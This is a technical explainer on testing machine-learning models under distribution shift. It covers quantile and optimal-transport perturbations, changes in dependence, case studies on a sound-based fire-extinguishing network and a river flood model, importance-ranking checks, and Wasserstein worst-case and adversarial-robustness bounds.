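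In a large dataset, ties have little effect on the overall correlation. If two columns have identical ranks and the shift ties 10% of the values in one of them, the Spearman correlation falls only from 1 to 0.9995. But within the tied group, one input is constant while the other still varies, which matters if the model is sensitive to that group.

Ties don't affect how the distance decomposes. A distribution with atoms has more than one copula, but the original copula is still one of them, so the exact solution remains the closest joint distribution.

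More than one perturbation may have the smallest Wasserstein distance, though. In the earlier example, 40% of patients had paid nothing and the projection moved a quarter of them to 50 dollars. With a single input, it makes no difference which patients move. With several inputs, moving the oldest quarter would create a new link between age and payment, while moving a random quarter would not. Both choices have the same Wasserstein distance, so the tester has to choose between them on other grounds. A random choice is the natural default, unless there is reason to think certain patients would start paying first.

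### Categories and impossible rows

A column of unordered categories has no meaningful quantiles. The fire-extinguisher dataset that Il Idrissi and colleagues use has 15,390 experiments, each with gasoline, kerosene or thinner as the fuel. A tester could code the fuels as 1, 2 and 3 and shift the median, but a different coding would give a different result. Fuel tank sizes do have an order, but the dataset has only five of them, so a quantile shift could produce a size that nobody tested. Il Idrissi and colleagues perturb only the airflow. To test a change in the mix of fuels, it makes more sense to reweight the rows so that, say, half of them use kerosene.

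Preserving ranks also doesn't guarantee that a row is possible. If the tester raises the median time worked from 9 to 20 years and leaves the ages alone, the exact solution changes only one value and preserves all the ranks. But the 31-year-old has now worked for 20 years, since the age of 11.

The airflow test may have a similar problem. The experimenters set the distance and the sound frequency and measured the resulting airflow, so the equipment may be unable to raise the airflow while the distance, frequency and loudness stay fixed. The river model is safer in this respect. Its formula takes the square root of the upstream level minus the downstream level, so it would fail if the downstream level were higher. No perturbation within the input ranges can cause this, because the upstream level stays between 54 and 56 metres and the downstream level between 49 and 51.

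When a formula determines one column from others, as body mass index is calculated from height and weight, the tester can perturb the basic columns and recompute the derived one. When a rule limits a column's values, a change of variables often helps. For example, if years worked can't exceed the years since age 16, the tester could replace years worked with the fraction of those years that the person has worked. Any fraction between 0 and 1 gives a possible row.

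Changing the variables also changes which relation the test keeps fixed. The Spearman correlation between age and this share is 0.6, compared with 0.9 between age and years worked. The tester has to decide which relation is more likely to hold after the expected change.

### Changing the dependence itself

In the river model, Il Idrissi and colleagues perturb four of the six inputs at once but keep the original dependence, including a correlation of 0.5 between the flow rate and the riverbed coefficient in the Gaussian copula they use. The test can't show what would happen if that correlation were 0 or 0.8.

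This can matter a great deal. Suppose a model raises an alert only when two inputs are both above their 90% quantiles. If the inputs are independent, the alert rate is 1%. If their ranks always agree, it is 10%, and if their ranks are exactly opposite, it is zero. These last two cases are the extremes that the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds allow. For two inputs, every copula $C$ satisfies

$$\max(u_1+u_2-1,\,0)\ \le\ C(u_1,u_2)\ \le\ \min(u_1,u_2).$$

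In their response to reviewers, Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend testing changes to the dependence separately from changes to the individual inputs. Otherwise the tester can't tell which change affected the output. The simplest way to change the dependence without changing any column's distribution is to swap values between rows. For instance, if the 31-year-old and the 38-year-old exchange their 9 and 8 years of work, the Spearman correlation rises from 0.9 to 1.

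Benoumechiara and colleagues keep the distribution of each input fixed and search for the dependence that gives the worst output. They describe the dependence between two inputs with a parametric copula and set its strength with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of rows that the two inputs rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. For each value of tau on a grid between −1 and 1, the algorithm simulates inputs, runs the model and computes the output quantile of interest. The lowest quantile found is the worst case, because a low output means failure in their setting. They prove that the estimate converges to the true minimum within the chosen copula family as the sample grows and the grid becomes finer.

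A full grid quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so trying ten values for each pair would take $10^{45}$ combinations. Benoumechiara and colleagues therefore use vine copulas, which build a joint dependence out of two-variable copulas, some of them conditional on other inputs. They assume that only a few pairs matter. A greedy algorithm adds the influential pairs one step at a time, but it may miss the true worst case. Their Python library, dep-impact, implements the method.

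They tested it on toy models and one industrial case. The worst case was often perfect dependence between two inputs, as expected when the output always rises or always falls with each input. Sometimes it was a less obvious dependence, so trying only the two extremes isn't enough. They also found that standard approaches could underestimate the risk.

The type of copula matters as well as the strength of the dependence. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) compared Gaussian and vine copulas for modelling the loads and other inputs of two simulated truss structures. The Gaussian copula gave biased output statistics, while the vine copula gave much more precise ones, even when estimated from limited data.

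Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest testing robustness over a class of vine copulas defined by the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. These bounds allow everything from perfect negative to perfect positive dependence, so narrower limits from an expert, such as a Kendall's tau between 0.2 and 0.6, would usually make the test more informative.

The constraints on products and squares that the theorem of Monteiro and Loubes allows can also change the dependence, although their experiments shift only means. Take two uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. To raise their correlation to 0.5 without changing the means or variances, the projection is

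$$(y_1,y_2)\mapsto(0.966\,y_1+0.259\,y_2,\ \ 0.259\,y_1+0.966\,y_2).$$

The Wasserstein distance is 0.37. Each new value combines both old values, so the shape of each column's distribution can change even though its mean and variance don't. For example, an input that could only be −1 or 1 would now take four different values.

This map scales the data by a factor of 1.22 along the diagonal where the inputs are equal and by 0.71 perpendicular to it. In axes aligned with these two directions, the map rescales each coordinate separately and leaves the copula unchanged. As del Barrio and colleagues emphasise, a copula depends on the choice of axes, so a change in dependence in one set of axes can be a change of scale in another.

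Rotating the axes does not simplify every change. Del Barrio and colleagues show that a uniform distribution on a disc and a two-dimensional standard normal distribution share no copula in any set of perpendicular axes. For such pairs, they look for the axes that maximize the sum of the squared distances between the two distributions along each axis. A tester who has data from before and after a real shift could use these axes to choose which combinations of inputs to perturb in future tests.

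### Quantiles for several inputs at once

Another proposal is to extend the quantile itself to several inputs. This is difficult because points in a plane have no natural order from smallest to largest. Beirlant, Buitendag and colleagues (2019), in *Center-outward quantiles and the measurement of multivariate risk*, use Marc Hallin's 2017 solution, which orders points from the centre of the distribution outwards.

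It uses optimal transport to map the distribution onto a ball of radius 1. A point's distance from the centre then shows how extreme the point is, and its direction shows in what way it is extreme. For a dataset, the map sends each point to a position on a regular grid in the ball. With a single input, the map is $2F_P-1$, so the median goes to 0 and the values between the 25% and 75% quantiles go to the inner half of the ball. With two inputs, the points that map to a given distance from the centre form a closed curve around the middle of the data.

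A tester could perturb such a curve, for instance by pushing the one that contains 90% of the probability outwards, towards high age and low income. This would change the individual inputs and their dependence together. Il Idrissi and colleagues proposed the idea in their 2022 preprint and still listed it as future work in the published article. They also argue there that these quantiles are harder to interpret because few people use them. Later work has applied the map to other problems. For example, *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* (2025) uses it to build regions that should contain a model's true output with a chosen probability.

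## Running the test and reading the result

Il Idrissi and colleagues applied the whole test, with smoothed quantile functions, to a neural network that predicts whether sound waves will put out a fire and to a formula that gives the water level of a river. They concluded that the network was robust and that the analysis of the river model was not, but they did not state a pass mark for either.

### Putting out fires with sound

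In each of the 15,390 fire experiments, the experimenters placed amplified subwoofers in a casing and pointed its opening at a burning liquid fuel. The sound waves push air out of the opening, and this air can put out the flame. The data record the size of the fuel tank, the type of fuel, the distance from the flame to the opening, the frequency and loudness of the sound, and the speed of the airflow. The flame went out in 48.97% of the experiments.

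Il Idrissi and colleagues trained a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. It correctly classified 95.15% of the training rows and 94.26% of the validation rows, which made up 5% of the data. Its AUROC was 0.992.

They perturbed the airflow because it has a clear decision boundary. In the original data, the network never predicts that a flame will survive an airflow above 12.3 metres per second (m/s), whatever the other inputs are. The 80% quantile of the airflow is 12 m/s, so shifting that quantile changes how many rows lie on each side of the boundary.

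Thirteen of the test's 14 constraints keep both ends and the quantiles from 10% to 60% fixed. The last moves the 80% quantile to 9.5 m/s at intensity −1 and to 14.5 m/s at intensity 1.

As the intensity rises, the network predicts more extinguished fires, which makes sense because a stronger airflow should put out more flames. The share of changed predictions is smallest near intensity 0 and grows in both directions. Il Idrissi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of stability near the decision boundary, but the evidence is weak because almost any classifier changes more predictions under a large shift than under a small one.

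The share of changed predictions should also be calculated over only the rows above the 60% quantile, because the other rows don't respond to the intensity. Even a very fragile network would keep its predictions on those other rows, which make up 60% of the data, apart from the effects of smoothing. If the shift changed 8% of all predictions, for example, that would be 20% of the predictions it could have changed.

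Il Idrissi and colleagues also plotted each row's new airflow against its old one and marked the rows whose prediction had changed. A row on the diagonal has the same airflow as before, so a marked row close to the diagonal means a small change in airflow was enough to change the prediction. They found such rows around 12 m/s and advise less confidence in predictions there. They found no such rows between 7 and 10 m/s or between 13 and 17 m/s, and consider the predictions in both ranges robust.

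The evidence for the lower of these ranges may be weaker than it looks. The 60% quantile can't be above 9.5 m/s, because otherwise the constraints would contradict each other at intensity −1. Some of the rows between 7 and 10 m/s may therefore belong to the part of the distribution that the test holds in place, in which case their predictions would be stable because the test hardly moved those rows.

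Finally, Il Idrissi and colleagues measured how important each input was to the network's predictions, and the importance values barely changed with the perturbation's intensity. They conclude that the network is globally robust to this perturbation and locally stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. That is a reasonable description of the plots. They don't address whether the network is robust enough for a particular use, which depends on how many changed predictions the user can accept.

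### Widening the range of a riverbed coefficient

The river model gives the highest water level of the year, in metres above sea level:

$$Y=Z_v+\left(\frac{Q}{B\,K_s\sqrt{(Z_m-Z_v)/L}}\right)^{3/5}.$$

$Q$ is the flow rate, $B$ and $L$ are the river's width and length, and $Z_m$ and $Z_v$ are the upstream and downstream levels. The riverbed coefficient $K_s$ is higher for smoother beds. It can be about 3 in a river full of algae and about 90 on smooth concrete. The original distribution of $K_s$ is normal with mean 35 and standard deviation 5, truncated at 20 and 50.

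Il Idrissi and colleagues varied the riverbed input's range from half its width to double, so that it runs from 5 to 65 at intensity 1. They also changed three other inputs by fixed amounts, mainly to show that the method can perturb several inputs together. For example, they raised the upper limit of the flow rate from 3,000 to 3,200 cubic metres per second and moved two of its quantiles towards the median. These changes apply at every intensity, so the effect of the riverbed alone is the difference between the results at intensity 1 and intensity 0. A comparison with the original distribution would also include the effects of the other changes.

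They simulated 100,000 sets of inputs at each intensity. The mean water level, its standard deviation, its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles and its minimum stayed stable. The maximum rose sharply once the range became wider than the original.

The formula shows why only the maximum changes. The table gives the water's height above the downstream level for two flow rates, with the other inputs at their central values.

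| Riverbed coefficient | Height at 1,000 m³/s | Height at 3,000 m³/s |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |
| 50 | 1.6 m | 3.0 m |
| 35 | 1.9 m | 3.7 m |
| 20 | 2.7 m | 5.2 m |
| 5 | 6.2 m | 12.0 m |

Lowering the coefficient from 20 to 5 multiplies the height by about 2.3, while raising it from 50 to 65 lowers the height by only 15%. Raising the limit on the flow rate adds only about 4% to the maximum height. A height of 12 metres would be rare even in the widened simulation, because the largest flows tend to occur with smooth beds.

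With the other inputs fixed, the maximum height given by the formula rises faster than exponentially, although Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the rise as exponential. It grows by a factor of 1.33 between intensity 0 and 0.5 and by a factor of 1.73 between 0.5 and 1, whereas exponential growth would have the same factor in both halves.

The stable 97.5% quantile is harder to interpret, because the widening comes from the smoothing. Polynomials of degree up to 12 leave most of the distribution close to where it was, whereas a straight line would make every coefficient between 5 and 65 equally likely. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second, with only the coefficient varying, the straight line would raise the 97.5% quantile of the height from 2.4 to 5.3 metres. The published curve therefore doesn't prove that high water remains rare, since the result depends on the degree of the polynomial.

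The importance of the inputs also changed as the range widened. The riverbed coefficient became more important, while the flow rate and downstream level became less important until the two were about equal. Although the order of the inputs stayed the same, Il Idrissi and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the variation in the output, did not seem robust. They evidently judged it by the sizes of the contributions as well as their order.

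### An accurate substitute that misses the floods

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, called a surrogate model. Il Idrissi and colleagues trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated examples to imitate the river formula. On 50,000 further examples, it explained 99.5% of the variance in the water level, the same as on the training data.

They then gave the surrogate the same perturbed inputs as the formula. Its mean, variance and 95% range agreed with the formula's, but its maximum did not rise as the riverbed range widened. They advise against using this surrogate to study rare events.

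The validation examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, so none had a riverbed coefficient below 20 and they could not have revealed the problem. The surrogate's disagreement with the formula is the most convincing result in either study. The formula gives the correct water level for every perturbed row, so the disagreement is a real error in the surrogate, whereas a changed prediction in the fire study may or may not be an error.

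A flat curve can be mistaken for robustness. Judged by its maximum alone, the surrogate looks more robust than the formula it imitates. For a surrogate, the useful curve shows its error relative to the original model. The tester can set a limit on this error in advance, in practical terms such as the dyke's safety margin in centimetres.

### Reading a curve against intensity

Monteiro and Loubes suggest two ways to read the curves. A curve that only rises or only falls gives an interpretable signal of how predictions change under the shift. An input whose curve consistently lies above the others has more influence on the output.

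The second rule works for curves of changed predictions, where a higher curve always means more change, but it can fail for curves of the share of positive predictions. An input that strongly lowers this share has a curve below the others at positive intensities, even though it may have the most influence. Here the tester should compare how far each curve moves from its value at intensity 0.

A reversal is a warning when experts expect the response to move in only one direction. For example, a fall in the predicted share of extinguished fires as the airflow rises would need an explanation. A steep change near intensity 0 is also a warning, because small shifts are the most likely to happen.

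Before running the model, the tester needs to decide the largest shift that could plausibly occur and the largest change in the quantity of interest that the user can accept. For the ward that can't cope once 40% of its patients trigger alerts, the limit is 40%, and the model fails if the curve reaches it within the plausible range. A tester who chooses the range after seeing the curve can easily end it just before the curve reaches the limit.

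The two curves in the fire study are more useful together. Let $u$ be the share of rows whose prediction changes from negative to positive, and $d$ the share that changes the other way. The share of changed predictions is $c=u+d$, and the rise in the share of positive predictions is $r=u-d$. Therefore

$$u=\frac{c+r}{2},\qquad d=\frac{c-r}{2}.$$

If the positive share rises from 49% to 52% while 9% of the predictions change, then 6% of the rows have become positive and 3% have become negative. If the test raised the airflow, the tester should examine the 3%, because the model now predicts that those flames survive, and more air shouldn't make survival more likely. The tester should first check that the airflow in those rows really rose, since smoothing can lower some values even when the test is meant to raise them.

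An average can also stay the same while groups of rows change in opposite directions. Suppose two fuels have the same number of rows. If the share of predicted successes rises by 6 points for gasoline and falls by 6 points for kerosene, the overall curve is flat. The tester can catch this by drawing a curve and setting a limit for each group that matters. The tester should choose the groups before the test, because with enough groups some will show large changes by chance. Fairness measures need particular care because a shifted dataset can make a biased classifier look fairer even though the classifier has not changed.

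### Setting the baseline at intensity 0

In the fire study, Il Idrissi and colleagues counted predictions that differed from those on the original, unsmoothed data, so their count can include changes caused by the smoothing alone.

The plot by Il Idrissi and colleagues probably shows some prediction changes caused by smoothing. Some predictions changed after small moves in rows with an airflow between 0 and 5 m/s. They deliberately leave these changes uninterpreted because the test targeted the decision boundary, and they recommend a separate test for the lower tail. But this tail lies in the part of the distribution that they held in place, where the fitted polynomials are the same at every intensity. The requested shift therefore can't have moved these rows, so the smoothing must have.

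A better baseline is the model's output on the smoothed data at intensity 0. If $T_\theta$ is the map that moves the rows at intensity $\theta$, the tester should count the rows for which

$$f(T_\theta(x))\ne f(T_0(x)),$$

instead of comparing $f(T_\theta(x))$ with $f(x)$.

Finding the share of predictions changed by the requested shift requires comparing the predictions at intensity 0 and intensity 1 row by row, because subtracting the two published values on the curve can give the wrong number. Suppose that, compared with the original data, 3% of the predictions have changed at intensity 0 and 8% at intensity 1. If the 3% are all among the 8%, the requested shift changed 5% of the predictions. If the two sets have no rows in common, it changed 11%, because the first 3% have returned to their original predictions. For the share of positive predictions, the tester can subtract the value at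 intensity 0, because changes in that share add up.

The smoothing needs its own limit on how many predictions it changes. If the user can accept changes in 5% of predictions and the smoothing alone changes 3%, the test is too crude for the decision. The tester can then add knots or raise the degree before looking at any other intensity.

### Mapping the predictions that change

A global curve shows how many predictions change, while a map like the one in the fire study shows where they change. Knowing where helps a user who can treat some predictions differently, for instance by sending patients near a decision boundary to a doctor.

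Every classifier's predictions change close to its decision boundary, so finding some changes is not a fault in itself. They are a warning when the perturbations that cause them are smaller than the ordinary error in the input. For example, if an instrument measures airflow to within 0.5 m/s, a prediction that changes after a perturbation of 0.3 m/s is already unreliable, even if the population never shifts. The threshold to set before the test is therefore a distance in the input's own units, together with the share of rows whose predictions may change within that distance. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe some perturbations as small but don't give a distance.

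A map at a single intensity can miss fragile rows. If the projection moves a row by 2 m/s and its prediction changes, the map shows a large move, though 0.1 m/s might have been enough. A tester who has run several intensities can record, for each row, the shortest move at which its prediction differed from the baseline. This needs no further model runs, though finer steps near intensity 0 make the recorded distance more accurate.

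Areas of a map with no changed predictions also need checking, because the model may be robust there or the perturbation may have barely moved those rows. Colouring the rows by how far they moved shows which is the case.

### Checking importance rankings

People often use a ranking of the inputs to decide which one to measure more carefully or monitor after deployment. The ranking depends on the input distribution as well as on the model, so a shift can change it even if the model is perfect.

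Sobol' indices are a common way to rank inputs. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the output's variance that input $i$ explains by itself. The total index $T_i$ is the share that would remain, on average, if one knew all the other inputs. In symbols,

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

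where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for every input except $i$. For example, if the output is the sum of two independent inputs with equal variances, each has an index of 0.5. Doubling the spread of one of them quadruples its variance and raises its index to 0.8, although the model is still a simple sum.

Il Idrissi and colleagues used Shapley effects, which are better suited to inputs that depend on one another. For the fire network, they used a version for yes-or-no outputs. A Shapley effect is the share of the output's variance that an input adds to what is already explained, averaged over all the orders in which one could learn the inputs. With two inputs, it is the average of $S_i$ and $T_i$. The effects always add up to 1, so when the riverbed coefficient's share rises, the other inputs' combined share must fall, even if they cause as much variation as before. Multiplying each effect by the output's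 variance shows whether their contributions have fallen too.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, look for the small change in the input distribution that alters a Sobol' index the most. They divide the input space into boxes and use a derivative to find out whether more probability in each box would raise or lower the index. To raise the index, they increase the density in the boxes where more probability would raise it, decrease the density in the others, and rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. If the original density is uniform and the size of the change is 0.2, the densities before rescaling are 1.2 and 0.8 times the original.

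Hart and Gremaud then recompute the indices by reweighting the existing model runs, so the check needs no new ones. The check produces an actual distribution, and the tester can see all the indices under it, which matters for ranking the inputs. With a separate error bar on each index, two bars might overlap even though no single distribution reverses the order of the two inputs. Hart and Gremaud also point out that the indices can change while the relative importance of the inputs stays the same, and they introduce normalized indices to check for this.

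A second method applies when the inputs are independent and only their individual distributions are uncertain. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, perturb each input's distribution separately and make larger changes to the inputs whose distributions affect the index most. The user has to set a threshold for how much the reweighting may increase the standard deviation of the estimate. Hart and Gremaud suggest 1.5 if the original estimate is precise. A ranking can change completely even when the increase stays within this threshold, so meeting it does not show that the ranking is robust.

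Both methods reweight values inside the original range, so neither could have shown what happens at a riverbed coefficient of 5. They are useful when the tester trusts the range but not the probabilities within it. If the range itself is in doubt, the tester has to move the data points and run the model again.

The threshold for a ranking depends on what people will do with it. If a hospital monitors only the two most important inputs, a new input entering the top two is a warning, but a swap between the fifth and sixth is not. Near-ties can also affect decisions. In the river study, the flow rate and the downstream level became about equally important, so an engineer who could measure only one of them more precisely would no longer have a clear choice. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap in importance counts as a difference, and that gap should at least exceed the sampling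 error.

A stable importance ranking doesn't imply stable predictions. In the fire study, predictions changed with the airflow while the importance values barely changed. A stable ranking therefore supports confidence in the explanation of the model, but relying on the predictions still requires the other two checks.

### Finding out whether the changes are right

When the test raises the airflow in one row of the fire study from 11 to 13 m/s and the network's prediction changes from a surviving flame to an extinguished one, the new prediction may well be right, and an unchanged one might have been wrong. The test can't show which prediction is correct, because nobody ran the experiment at the new airflow.

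For a yes-or-no outcome, a correct prediction remains correct if the prediction and the true label both change or both stay the same. If it is safe to assume that no labels change, as with slightly brighter photographs, the share of changed predictions limits how much the accuracy can change. Suppose a model is 94% accurate and the shift changes 10% of its predictions. Its new accuracy is at least 84%, if all the changed predictions were correct before, and at most 96%, if the changes correct all the errors and make another 4% of the predictions wrong. If the labels may change too, these limits no longer hold, and a model could be wrong about many rows even if none of its predictions change.

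The best remedy is to obtain some labels. Researchers can light another fire at the new airflow, if the equipment can produce it, and engineers checking a surrogate can run the original simulation. They should sample at random from both the rows whose predictions changed and the rows whose predictions did not, because checking only the first group would miss cases where the prediction should have changed but did not.

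Hospitals and banks usually can't create such labels and have to wait for a real change. Neither the fire study nor the river study compares its results with what happened after a real change. A tester can make that comparison possible by saving the curves before the model goes into use. If the 80% quantile of an input later moves, the tester can find the corresponding intensity on the saved curve and compare the predicted share of positives with the share the model now produces. A large difference would mean that the population changed in ways the projection did not represent. This comparison needs no labels, but the tester can't measure accuracy until the outcomes arrive.

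## Finding the worst small shift and the smallest harmful one

In every test so far, someone specifies a change, and the projection onto that change depends only on the data. Searching for the worst shift within a given distance, or for the smallest harmful shift, doesn't require a specified change, but the result also depends on the model.

### The worst case within a radius

Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's loss on a row when its inputs move to $x$ and its label stays the same. The worst-case loss within a radius $\rho$ is

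$$V(\rho)=\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

Written this way, the problem is a search over every distribution in the Wasserstein ball. Its dual has a single unknown number, $\gamma$:

$$V(\rho)=\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sup_x\bigl(\ell(x)-\gamma\|x-X\|^2\bigr)\Bigr]\right\}.$$

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) credit Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) with this result for datasets, and Blanchet and Murthy (2019) and Gao and Kleywegt (2022) with versions for general distributions.

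The multiplier $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving data. Each row moves to the point that maximizes its loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. When $\gamma$ is low, the rows move far enough to exceed the limit of $\rho^2$ on mean squared distance, and when it is high, they hardly move. For any $\gamma \ge 0$, the mean of these maxima plus $\gamma\rho^2$ is an upper bound on the worst-case mean loss, because a shift within the radius has a mean penalty of at most $\gamma\rho^2$ and no row can exceed its own maximum. With the right choice of $\gamma$, the bound equals the worst case.

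Suppose a model classifies ten points correctly, each with a weight of 0.1. The three nearest to the decision boundary are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 away, and the other seven are at least 0.5 away. The loss is 1 for a point that reaches the boundary and 0 otherwise. With a radius of 0.1, the sum of the squared distances moved, each multiplied by the weight moved, can be at most 0.01. The worst shift moves the points nearest to the boundary first.

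| Distance to the boundary | Cost of moving the whole point | Budget left | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0 | 23.1% |

The last 0.005 pays for only 31.25% of the third point, which adds 3.1% to the error rate. (If rows can't split, the worst case is 20%. In a dataset with thousands of rows the difference is negligible.)

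The dual gives the same answer. A point at distance $d$ contributes $1-\gamma d^2$ if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. At a price of 6.25, the third point is exactly not worth moving, and the total is

$$6.25\times 0.01+0.1\,(0.9375+0.75)=0.23125.$$

Lagrange multipliers of 5 and 10 give valid but loose bounds of 24.5% and 25%. The best multiplier also implies that allowing another 0.001 of mean squared distance would cause another 0.625% of the mass to be misclassified.

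If each point could move by at most 0.1, only the nearest would reach the boundary and the error rate would be 10%. Standard adversarial attacks on images use this kind of pointwise limit, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes training against them as a special case of the Wasserstein worst case. A $W_2$ ball limits only the mean squared distance, so leaving the seven distant points in place lets the others move further.

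### A formula for very small radii

For a smooth loss, the tester can estimate the worst case without searching. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove that

$$V(\rho)=V(0)+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell(X)\|^2}+o(\rho),$$

where $o(\rho)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than the radius. The slope is the root mean square of the gradient norms, which show how steeply the loss rises around each row. To first order, the worst shift moves each row in the direction of its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length.

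For example, suppose a model's errors on five rows are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the loss is the squared error, and raising the input by 1 raises the error by 1. The average loss is 11 and the slope is $2\sqrt{11}\approx 6.63$. At a radius of $\rho = 0.1$, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 11.66, and the exact value, $(\sqrt{11}+\rho)^2$, is 11.67. At a radius of 1, the formula gives 17.6 and the exact value is 18.6. The formula omits the $\rho^2$ term. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) gives an explicit second-order term for much more general quantities.

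The formula does not work for an error rate. In the example with ten points, the loss is flat around every point, so every gradient is zero and the formula gives no increase in error at any radius. The true worst-case error rate has zero slope at radius zero but reaches 23.1% at a radius of 0.1. A tester has to apply the formula to a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, and then translate the result into accuracy.

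Bartl and colleagues also found that retraining helps little at very small radii. If a model is the only one in its family that minimises the average loss, the best robust model has the same worst-case loss as that model, to first order in the radius. Deep networks rarely reach that exact minimum, so the result applies less directly to them.

Bai and colleagues applied the formula to image classifiers. Their estimate of the accuracy that survives the worst shift is

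$$\frac{A_\rho}{A_0}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{L_{\text{wrong}}-L-\rho G}{L_{\text{wrong}}-L},$$

where $A_0$ and $A_\rho$ are the accuracies before and after the shift, $L$ is the average loss, $L_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average loss on misclassified images, and $G$ is the root mean square gradient. The idea is that the average loss mixes a low value on correctly classified images with a high value on the others. If those two values barely change, a rise in the average tells how many images have changed groups. With $L=0.5$, $L_{\text{wrong}}=2.5$, $G=4$ and a radius of 0.1, the ratio is 0.8, so a model with 90% accuracy would keep about 72%.

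For batches of 100 images and six network architectures, Bai and colleagues bounded the accuracy under a pointwise attack in 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, while AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, took 175 to 2,369 seconds. But the inequality holds only as the radius shrinks to zero. At a commonly used attack size, the lower bound was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is useful for screening but does not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

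### Searching for damage in a neural network

At larger radii the tester has to solve the dual's inner problem, which means finding the most damaging place to move each row. A deep network's loss has many local maxima, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches. The shift it finds is achievable, so the resulting damage is a lower bound on the worst case, but a much worse shift may exist.

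Bai and colleagues found that a search for the worst shift can miss much of the possible damage. They attacked networks from RobustBench, a collection of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. When AutoAttack could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, average accuracy fell to 57.7%. They then let the size of the change vary between images while keeping the same limit on its root mean square. This wider ball contains every attack allowed under the original limit, so the worst-case accuracy can't be higher than 57.7%. Yet a search using a common attack loss, the difference of logits ratio, left accuracy at 79.0%, missing at least 21 points of damage. After they changed the loss to ignore images that the network already misclassified, the search brought accuracy down to 45.5%.

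A search can also waste its budget by moving points farther than necessary. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two data points, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Separate gradient searches send the first to (2.17, 1.98) and the second to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations gives the same perturbed distribution and reduces the total to 28.0. When there is a single input, sorting removes such crossed pairs, and gradient ascent with small enough steps never creates them. With two inputs, gradient ascent can cross points even when the steps are small.

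Their first remedy tests each row in a batch at the destinations found for the other rows, then continues climbing from the best one. They prove that the result approaches the true worst case as the batch grows. Their second remedy learns a single transport map whose structure rules out wasteful crossings. This map also works on rows outside the batch.

The published experiments use these searches to train classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about testing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a network trained against separate gradient searches was 48.9% accurate under AutoAttack. Accuracy rose to 54.5% with shared destinations and 57.7% with the learned map, most likely because the separate searches had missed damaging shifts during training.

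### Bounds from above

For a guarantee, the tester needs an upper bound on the damage. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price $\gamma$ and drop the radius. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, each row's problem has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. The dual then turns the result into a certificate,

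$$V(\rho)\le\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\max_x\bigl(\ell(x)-\gamma\|x-X\|^2\bigr)\Bigr],$$

which holds at every radius. It is exact at the radius that the moved rows have actually travelled. In the example with ten points, a price of 10 moves the two nearest points, at a mean squared distance of 0.005. At that radius (about 0.071) the bound is 20%, which is the true worst case, whereas at a radius of 0.1 it is 25%.

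The difficulty is setting the penalty $\gamma$ high enough. It must exceed half of $K$, where $K$ limits how fast the loss gradient can change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even the simpler constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change, is intractable to compute exactly, and that known upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, are around a million. If $K$ were also a million, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 500,000. A row moves by the slope of its loss divided by $2\gamma$, so a row with a slope of 10 would move by less than 0.00001. The certificate would then be valid only for shifts too small to matter.

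Other methods certify individual inputs. Bai and colleagues list exact solvers, linear and semidefinite relaxations, bounds on the network's rate of change, and smoothing with random noise. A relaxation replaces the network with simpler constraints that allow everything the network can do and possibly more. If no small change to an input crosses the boundary under those constraints, none does in the network.

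The tester can combine such certificates with attacks to bracket the worst-case error rate. A certificate gives a lower bound on a point's distance to the decision boundary, and an attack gives an upper bound. Suppose the three nearest points have certified distances of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.3 and attack distances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45, and both distances are larger for the other seven points. Using the budget of 0.01 on the certified distances gives an error rate of 27.9%, and using it on the attack distances gives 21.4%, so the worst-case rate lies between the two. If that gap is too wide for a decision, better certificates for the few points nearest the boundary will narrow it most.

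### The smallest harmful shift

The reverse problem is to fix a level of harm and find the smallest shift that causes it. In the example with ten points, the smallest shift that reaches a 30% error rate moves the three nearest points. Its squared distance is 0.021, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.021}\approx 0.145$.

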